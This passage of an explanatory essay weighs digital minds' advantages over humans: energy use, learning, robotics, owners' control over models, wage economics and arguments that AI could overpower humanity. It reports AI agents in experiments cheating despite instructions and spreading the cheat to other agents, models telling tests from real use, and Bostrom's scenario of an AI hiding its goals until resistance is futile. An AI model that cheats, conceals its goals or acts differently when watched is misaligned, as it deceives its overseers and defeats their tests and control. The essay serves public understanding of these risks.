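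Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. In the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, cheating started without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents used the trick to clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers but had no way to stop the others.

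Honest agents can have more influence if they speak up early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, the number fell to 12, and after two it fell to 2. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted the cheat. At that point, 82% of agents cheated despite being told that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade cheating.

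## Which advantages do humans keep?

Thousands of copies of a digital mind working day and night use a lot of electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and for decades no machine could do comparable work on so little power.

### Energy for the same work

According to *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025), a brain draws nearly the same power whether its owner is resting or thinking hard. The energy it uses during a task is therefore 20 watts multiplied by the time the task takes. People speak about 200 words a minute in conversation, so each word takes 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compared this figure with measurements of 12 language models on modern AI chips and found that the models generally used less energy per word.

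A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that a large, efficient AI service uses a median of 0.31 Wh to answer a query. A brain uses that much in 56 seconds.

Mathematics problems allow a fairer comparison, because answers are either right or wrong. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports the energy that 86 freely downloadable models used on standard tests. One was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which gives strong school students three hours for 15 questions. A student's brain uses 60 Wh in that time, or 5 Wh per correct answer if the student gets 12 right. Among models that got at least 80% right, a correct answer took between 1.5 Wh (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) and 50 Wh (GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company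 Z.ai). The model figures cover only the AI chips. Google's measurements of its own service suggest that the totals would be about 1.7 times higher with the rest of the data centre included.

The blog post *llms are as energy efficient as brains* makes a rougher estimate for office work. For professional tasks that take a person about 404 minutes, the brain uses 135 Wh, and the post estimates from token counts that an AI agent uses 50 to 500 Wh.

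| Task | Brain (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word of conversation | 6 joules | 30 joules | Generally under 6 joules |
| One correct AIME answer, at 80% accuracy | 5 Wh | 25 Wh | About 2.6 to 85 Wh |
| Office task of nearly seven hours | 135 Wh | 670 Wh | 50 to 500 Wh |

A brain cannot work without a body, so the whole-body column is arguably the fairer comparison. But people use that energy whether or not an AI does their work, so giving a task to an agent adds to total energy use. The per-word comparison also counts energy the brain uses for things other than speech, such as seeing, hearing and balance.

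The energy use of the leading commercial models is harder to assess because companies such as Anthropic publish no figures. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated energy use from eight weeks of his personal records of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median session used around 600 Wh, with a plausible range of 250 to 1,200. A human brain could run for about 30 hours on 600 Wh. About 96% of the tokens came from the agent rereading its own context.

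Energy figures for a typical query don't reflect such heavy use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests consumed about 60% of the electricity. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that some agent runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same programming task. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) put the carbon footprint of AI-assisted programming at 20 to 44 times that of manual work on the same contest problems.

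The human lead in energy efficiency is shrinking for any fixed task. The Climate Brink cites estimates that AI chips double their energy efficiency about every two years, and Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in one year. But developers have used much of the gain to run more demanding models. Yang and Armour found no clear improvement over time in the energy models used per point scored on their tests. Newer models scored higher, but those that reason at length also used more energy.

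AI's total power consumption is rising quickly. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and projects that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. For comparison, eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts.

### Why a brain needs so little power

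A brain stores what it knows in its synapses, the junctions between neurons, and also uses them to calculate. Computers keep memory and processing apart, so an AI chip must keep moving a model's weights from memory to the circuits that use them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes this separation as one reason AI is inefficient.

Neurons also fire rarely, about 0.7 times a second on average. With 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, the brain therefore performs 70 to 700 trillion synaptic operations a second, or 3.5 to 35 trillion per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems that Olin-Ammentorp compared with the brain fell below even the lower figure, but some that use less precise numbers reached it. The trend suggests that within about ten years, a digital multiplication could need no more energy than a synaptic operation.

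*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) adds that the brain's three-dimensional structure keeps its wiring short, and that the brain mixes continuous signals with all-or-nothing pulses and tolerates noise. Digital chips use energy to make every result exact. Companies may keep paying for that exactness, because without it a model's knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed, as in Hinton's mortal computers.

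Digital models match the brain per word only by serving many people at once. Suppose that loading the weights takes energy k, and that each user's token takes a further m. With b users in a batch, the energy per token is

energy per token = m + k / b

Some of the energy a model uses is shared among the users it serves at once, so a lone user accounts for all of it, while 100 users account for a hundredth each. When Yang and Armour ran seven model set-ups with one request at a time, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average as under heavy load. A brain is efficient while serving only one person, wherever that person is. This part of the human lead looks more durable, and it matters most for a robot that has to carry its own computer and battery.

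### Learning from little data

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest first held in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many words as a child hears by early adolescence. Llama 3 therefore trained on about 110,000 times as many words as a child that age has heard.

Models can learn grammar from far less text than that. The contest's organisers reported that, on their language tests, the best entry in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But it could not do a chatbot's work, which requires knowledge of law, chemistry and many other subjects that no child picks up from conversation. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and their brains start with some structure. *NeuroAI and Beyond* notes, for example, that a developing brain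 has cells that detect edges before it learns any particular task.

Practice is easier to measure in video games. In 2015 a DeepMind program played each of 49 Atari games for the equivalent of about 38 days and reached scores comparable to those of a professional tester who had practised for about two hours. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built a program that beat the typical human score after two hours of play. It learned to predict how each game would respond and used those predictions to plan its moves, with extra computing making up for less experience.

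A trained model can sometimes learn a new subject from very little material. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested similar models and found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example sentences, not its explanations of grammar. Gemini also lost what it had learned when its context window was cleared.

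People also need far less energy to learn. At 100 watts, a human body uses about 22 million watt-hours in 25 years, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with the energy used to train a model with 10 billion weights. Training the largest models takes billions of watt-hours, though a company has to train each model only once.

The human lead in learning narrow skills from limited practice has shrunk a lot. The lead in learning on the job has lasted better, because a new employee gets steadily more useful over months, while most models still have fixed weights. Genewein and colleagues think developers could make up for a shortage of good training data by letting models learn from their own activity, in simulations and in the real world. Learning this way is hardest where every attempt takes time and can break something, as in physical work.

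### How good are robots at physical work?

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The best robot a year earlier took 21.50 seconds. But Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) also reports that only one team completed the 4 × 100 metres relay, in more than four minutes. A member of that team said that passing the baton was among the biggest difficulties.

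Handling objects is still digital minds' main weakness. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test that Artificial Analysis released on 25 November. Nine leading language models each controlled a simulated humanoid by writing programs for it, after five practice runs per task. All nine steered it perfectly around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks.

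Better control software can bring quick gains. The same article describes an experiment in which Astra directed real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, a job a person could do in seconds. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes. The cost of running the model fell from about $164 to $13 per attempt.

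Robots with specially trained models do better at housework. The American company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never entered. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, compared with 9% for a version of the model without prior training on records of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, but the gap suggests that a lack of data was a large part of the problem, and companies can collect more. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would have to succeed almost every time, including around children, pets and hot appliances.

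Factory work is easier for robots because it repeats. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. It worked only around 29 hours a week, so its ability to work without sleep made little difference. Conventional industrial robots are far more common, with five million in use worldwide in 2025.

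Test scores are a poor guide to how soon robots will match people at physical work. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, because it did well on those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that specialised models beat it at precise movements, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) expects robots to need many years, perhaps decades, to match people's flexibility, reliability and ability to handle jobs lasting hours. The human lead in physical work is shrinking but is still much larger than the lead in desk work.

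### What keeps a digital mind running

A digital mind also depends on physical work that people do. Less than half of an AI data centre's electricity goes to the chips, according to Ostrovsky, and much of the rest goes to cooling. Companies have struggled to get grid connections, so some have built their own gas-fired generators. The chips come from a few very complex factories, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

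Hardware breaks often when thousands of chips run together. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required substantial work from staff, but people still had to make and install the replacement parts.

A human body heals cuts, mends broken bones and replaces its red blood cells about every four months, using only food, water and air. It still ages and dies, unlike a backed-up file. But people can raise the next generation without any industry, and did so for roughly 300,000 years, whereas making a modern chip takes thousands of specialist suppliers.

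Today's population depends on industry more than that comparison implies, since about half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser. A collapse of industry would kill a great many people, but some would survive. The collapse would also stop digital minds from replacing their chips.

Humans' advantage in physical work looks secure for now, and it limits how an AI could seize power. It would weaken as robots became able to run power stations, repair data centres and build more robots. Robots that can't load a dishwasher are some way from doing that, although they could do specialised industrial work without mastering every household task.

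### Who benefits from software that people can change?

The owners of a digital mind can also use the flexibility that lets it copy and improve itself. They can pause a model, restore an earlier version, or put it in the same situation a thousand times to see how often it misbehaves. An employer can't do this with a person, because the person would remember the previous attempts.

Yang and Armour gave the same questions to 86 models in 134 configurations. On some models they switched extended reasoning on and off without changing anything else. Extended reasoning raised the average score by 6.3 points and multiplied the energy used by about 3.7, but in eight of 44 pairs the model scored worse with it. Companies cannot test their staff this precisely to learn which working habits are worthwhile.

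Ostrovsky reports that AI companies spend many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. At OpenAI and two Chinese companies, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing spent on research and development. Each discarded version gives developers a chance to remove a fault before release.

Testing has limits because a model may behave differently once it is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Owners may also choose the version that earns the most money over the safest one.

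Only those who hold a copy of a model have this control over that copy. Yang and Armour could run the models they used without asking the companies that made them, because anyone can download the weights. Those companies cannot pause, reset or recall the downloaded copies. If a model's weights stay private, its owners' advantage should last as long as they keep the weights secure and control the machines that run the model.

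## Could these advantages let AI displace human workers?

The owner of a model can hire it out and run another copy whenever there is more paid work. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson analyzed how this kind of copying could affect wages.

### Copying a lawyer

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own job. She agrees if contract lawyers earn far more than the copy needs to live on, since it could then even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and uploads who accept it keep making copies until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest wage that any one of them will work for. There would then be more contract lawyers, but many of the original ones would have lost their work to copies of a single colleague.

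Hanson expected total wealth to rise and preferred taxing uploads to holding them back. He also named some limits. Copies of one person think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades, and people learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time. His argument resembles Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until wages barely support life. A critique on Econlib calls that theory a "colossal failure" for biological humans but accepts that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

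Today's models have no living standard to protect, so their wage could fall to the cost of running them. Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage of a copyable worker:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training / number of copies) + a small premium

The premium is the amount needed to get two good workers to compete for the job. SaaStr, a software-industry company that uses an agent for its marketing, gives a current figure for the hardware in *An hour with our top AI agent cost $13.42*. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put GPT-6 Astra at under $6 an hour in September 2026.

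Suppose an agent costs $13 an hour to run, and preparing it for contract law costs $10 million. If 10,000 copies each work 5,000 hours a year, the preparation adds $1,000 per copy, or 20 cents an hour, in the first year. With ten copies, it would add $200 an hour. If human lawyers charge $100 an hour, the owner of 10,000 copies could charge $90 and make a large profit until a rival offered $80. Competition would push the price towards $13.20.

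Without rivals, the owner could keep charging just under $100, and the main effect would be to move lawyers' income to the owner. At present, the sellers compete. Anthropic cut the price of its top models by 20% on 9 November 2026 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had outscored Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. However, OpenAI ran Claude Fable 5.2 at the most expensive setting and its own model at a lower one (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

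### What a finished job costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to estimate what AI agents cost for each hour a person would need to do the same task. The cheapest rates ranged from $0.40 to $40, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. But costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per human hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and it failed half of them.

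Ord thought that hourly costs were probably rising from one generation of models to the next. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that it had found no such rise relative to human costs. Time horizons grew almost as fast even when each agent could spend only 1/32 of what a person would cost. Ord and Redwood agree that agents are much cheaper than people on tasks well within the agents' abilities.

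AI agents can lose their cost advantage on harder work. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers spend about $2,500 worth of time for each 1% gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents were better value than humans only up to a total budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. METR did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

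Human checking also adds to the cost of using AI agents. Suppose an agent drafts a contract for $13 and gets it right half the time, while a lawyer paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each draft. Each attempt costs $13 + $25 = $38, and a good contract takes two attempts on average, so it costs $76. Even if the agent were free, a good contract would still cost $50. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as the main limit on how much an economy can gain from agents, and warns that companies that skip it will produce work that only looks useful.

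### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Economists often reply to arguments like Hanson's with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Two parties can gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. For example, a company that needs both reports and letters may gain by giving one task to an AI copy and the other to a person, even if the AI can write more of either.

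| | Reports per hour | Letters per hour | Reports given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copy | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The copy could write half a report in the time it needs to write a letter, but the person could write only a tenth of a report in the time they need to write a letter. The company therefore does best when the person writes letters and the copy writes reports.

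How much the person earns depends on how easily the company can get another copy. Suppose it cannot get any more, all its copies are busy, and each report brings in $20. When the person spends an hour writing ten letters, a copy saves half an hour, in which it can write five more reports worth $100 in total. The company would gain by paying the person up to $100 an hour, though the person could earn only $20 an hour by writing reports.

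Now suppose that the company can run another copy for $13 an hour. Having the person write the ten letters saves it $6.50, so it will not pay more than that. Competition would also push the price of a report down to about $1.30, so the person could not earn more by writing reports. The comparative advantage is as large as before, but the wage is far below California's minimum of $16.90. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) points out that the principle shows that trade benefits both sides, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to buy food.

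The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has turned this into a general result. In an economy where computers can do all valuable work, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, shows that wages approach a ceiling:

highest wage = price of compute × compute needed to do the same work

In the example, letters that take the person an hour take a copy half an hour. The person's wage therefore depends on the price of compute. It can be high while compute is scarce and expensive, but it falls as compute gets cheaper, unless the person does something that takes a great deal of compute to replace.

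Scarce compute could protect many jobs for a while. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, a task that costs 1,000 times as much to automate as to have a person do would take about ten years to break even. It would take about five at the fourfold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

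Thompson and colleagues also thought some abilities might need vastly more compute. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which the best AI scored 16% and the average person 62%. Less than a year later, according to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the test's successor.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo's result implies that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people did before it existed, they would earn at least the old wages. In a competitive economy nobody can raise output by moving workers this way, so workers must already be producing, and earning, at least that much in total. Some occupations could still lose heavily. Labour's share of all income would shrink towards zero, because compute would keep growing while the number of workers would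 not.

The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for it. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares against an economy with no automation. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so completing it could leave them worse off.

The economist Philip Trammell, in an essay on the ambiguous effect of full automation on wages, shows how much depends on such scarcity. Suppose that output is simply the sum of what machines and people produce. Adding machines then leaves wages unchanged, because each person still adds as much as before. But if land or energy is limited, Trammell writes output as a square root:

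output = √(machine work + human work)

Suppose output is the square root of total work. The wage for one unit of human work is what it adds to output, which is 1 / (2 × output). If total work rises from 100 units to 10,000, output rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, but the wage falls to a tenth of what it was, from 0.05 to 0.005.

Trammell thinks the first case is closer to today's economy, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. Barnett agrees that new technology could keep wages high for years, but he expects that progress will eventually slow and that land and energy will become the limits. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal guesses about wages alone, and people might still live well on investments or public payments.

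Wages could also fall for a reason that does not depend on land. Investors may stop buying the offices, tools and vehicles that make people productive if they earn more from data centres.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

All these models assume that machines can do everything. If some tasks still need people, automating the others can raise wages. Suppose a legal case takes five hours of drafting and one hour in court, and an AI takes over the drafting. Each lawyer can now handle six times as many cases. If lower prices bring in six times as many cases, every lawyer keeps working and each hour in court is worth more. If the number of cases stays the same, five out of six lawyers are no longer needed.

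Economists call the tasks still left to people weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) estimates that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs, and argues that weak links will limit how much growth AI can add. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* found that wages rise while computers do a few jobs and can fall once they do most of them.

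People may not keep the remaining tasks for long. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which AI learns to do people's work from the data that work produces. When tasks in this economy depend on one another, it needs more human work, which creates more data, and in the long run wages stop growing.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that the change could be sudden. It models an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are poor at both skills but help teams work together. It measures wages in multiples of the cost of running one AI copy. When companies can run copies with average human abilities, the coders' and writers' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, but all 14 people keep their jobs. If AI becomes superhuman at coding and writing, the coders and writers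 earn 0.39, and the coordinators, who now work with the copies, earn 0.48.

In another version, people refuse to work for a wage below 1, and AI gradually gets better at co-ordination. All twelve specialists stay employed until all-AI companies become cheaper than human ones, and then all twelve lose their jobs at once. The numbers are illustrative, but if the mechanism is right, steady employment today is weak evidence of what will happen once AI passes such a threshold.

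### How much paid work can agents do?

The most direct test of agents on paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, game design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept their work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

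In October 2025 the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as incomplete work or files that would not open. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The index covers only self-contained projects with a written brief, so the score does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. It leaves out physical work and work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. A customer also still has to check whether a given project is one of the 41%. Even so, the score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, and freelancers who sell this kind of work already face a capable competitor.

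Ordinary office work is harder for agents because much of what an employee knows never appears in a brief. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

One would expect displacement to appear first in call centres, because the work consists of conversation and most of it is already on a computer. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

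The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but there could be other causes, such as customers moving to apps and websites. The decline is also not universal. Call centres and outsourcing firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to a figure from the country's industry association that The Straits Times reported in November 2026.

Counts of layoffs are less reliable. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. But the count leaves out companies that stop hiring rather than lay people off.

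A hiring slowdown would hurt young people most. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a study of payroll records for millions of American workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. One explanation is that AI replaces what people learn from books more easily than what they learn on the job.

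The researchers compared workers within the same companies, so a bad year for an employer cannot explain the gap. They could not fully exclude other causes, such as technology companies cutting junior posts after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A Danish study of 25,000 workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, also from 2025, found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies predate the much stronger agents of 2026.

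Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, called AI's effects on the labour market so far "relatively muted". They say the effects may stay small, or large ones may only be starting. In their modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations 34% higher. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could also limit the physical work available to displaced workers.

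### Do employers want workers who never sleep?

Sellers of AI often advertise its stamina. In 2024 the American start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans" and the promise that its AI workers would not complain about work-life balance. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Artisan was still hiring humans.

An AI agent's ability to work around the clock saves an employer less than slogans about it suggest. If an agent costs $13 an hour to run, running it for all 168 hours of the week does not lower that rate. The saving is largest on quiet night shifts, because an agent costs almost nothing while it waits for a call. On a busy daytime help line, the price and quality of each conversation matter much more.

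In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant, available around the clock in 23 countries, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, resolved problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and would add $40 million to that year's profit.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, though its AI assistant kept the same hours and still handled most conversations. Siemiatkowski's explanation suggests that Klarna turned to the assistant to save money and partly reversed that decision because quality had suffered.

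In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It said the system had reduced the number of calls reaching staff by 2,000 a week. The workers' union took the dispute to a tribunal, and in August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not considered everything relevant, and let the workers keep their jobs. According to the union, calls had been increasing, and the bank had been offering staff overtime to answer them.

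## Could these advantages let AI overpower humanity?

To overpower humanity, AI systems would have to act against people's wishes and win, so the argument that they could has more steps than the argument about jobs.

### The argument in four premises

In 2013 the legal scholar John Danaher discussed Sotala's list of advantages on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. He used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI systems could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. The claim supports one premise of what he called a "doomsday" argument. The first premise is that doom for humans is likely if something is vastly more powerful than they are and has goals that undermine theirs. The second is that any AI that surpasses people is likely to have both that power and such goals. The conclusion is that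 building one would likely lead to doom.

Danaher thought Sotala had made a reasonably strong case that machines would have advantages. Someone still had to show that the advantages were "of the right kind", meaning the kind that could lead to doom. The argument is easier to test after splitting the claim about power in two and adding a premise about resistance:

1. Digital minds will gain large advantages over humans.
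2. These advantages will add up to more power than humanity has.
3. The goals of these minds will conflict with human goals.
4. Nobody will be able to stop them in time.

If all four are true, AI will overpower humanity. The advantages support some of them much better than others.

| Premise | Support from the advantages | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large advantages | Strong, since AI systems already have many of them | Whether people keep their lead in physical work and learning on the job |
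| More power than humanity | Partial, since speed and copying multiply whatever a mind can do | Access to money, weapons, factories and human allies |
| Conflicting goals | None | What training teaches AI systems to pursue, and what their owners ask for |
| Nobody can stop them | Partial, since fast minds leave people less time to react | The quality of monitoring and security, and whether the people in charge would act |

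*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also includes the premise that people might create such systems without enough safeguards despite knowing the risks.

A chain of plausible premises can still have an unlikely conclusion. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely each step in the argument was by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. He summarised the report in *video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*.

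| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at an expert level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
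| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Even if every step were 90% likely, the total would be only 53%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method also biases the total downward, because someone who hedges at every step will get a lower total by dividing the same argument into more steps.

### How a small lead could become decisive

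Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument about power. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give its holder complete control of the world. A government, a company or an AI could have one.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose that two projects double their abilities every T months and that one is L months ahead. The leader's abilities are then greater by a factor of

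lead = 2^(L/T)

A project with a six-month head start would be 1.4 times as capable as its rival if abilities doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if they doubled every month. Bostrom therefore asked how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. He expected that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage if this took hours or days, and that several projects would probably share power if it took decades.

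Bostrom's argument relies more on self-improvement than on any other advantage. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its ability, so progress speeds up unless the remaining improvements become harder to find just as quickly. In his takeover scenario, an AI first becomes good at AI research and uses that skill to acquire others, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy. It hides its goals while it is weak and acts openly only when resistance would be useless.

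The philosopher David Thorstad disputed this growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing in part that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argued that bottlenecks limit growth, much as Amdahl's law predicts for computing. He added that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing to keep improving at a constant rate.

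Bostrom's side can reply that AI researchers could be copied, so their numbers could grow as the problems got harder. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software and got values both above and below 1. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and the calculation assumes that these are not in short supply.

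In a November 2026 interview, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, discussed newer evidence from inside AI companies. He said the data are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over 6 to 12 months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power (quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). According to his account in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a similar conclusion. They could not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check them. Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, with low confidence.

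According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also argued that AI's advances in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. He acknowledged that AI research is "messier" and depends more on computing power, though it also attracts much more investment. A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI research is not about to stall, but it is still far slower than abilities doubling every month, the sort of growth that would make a six-month lead decisive.

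### Could AI win without a body?

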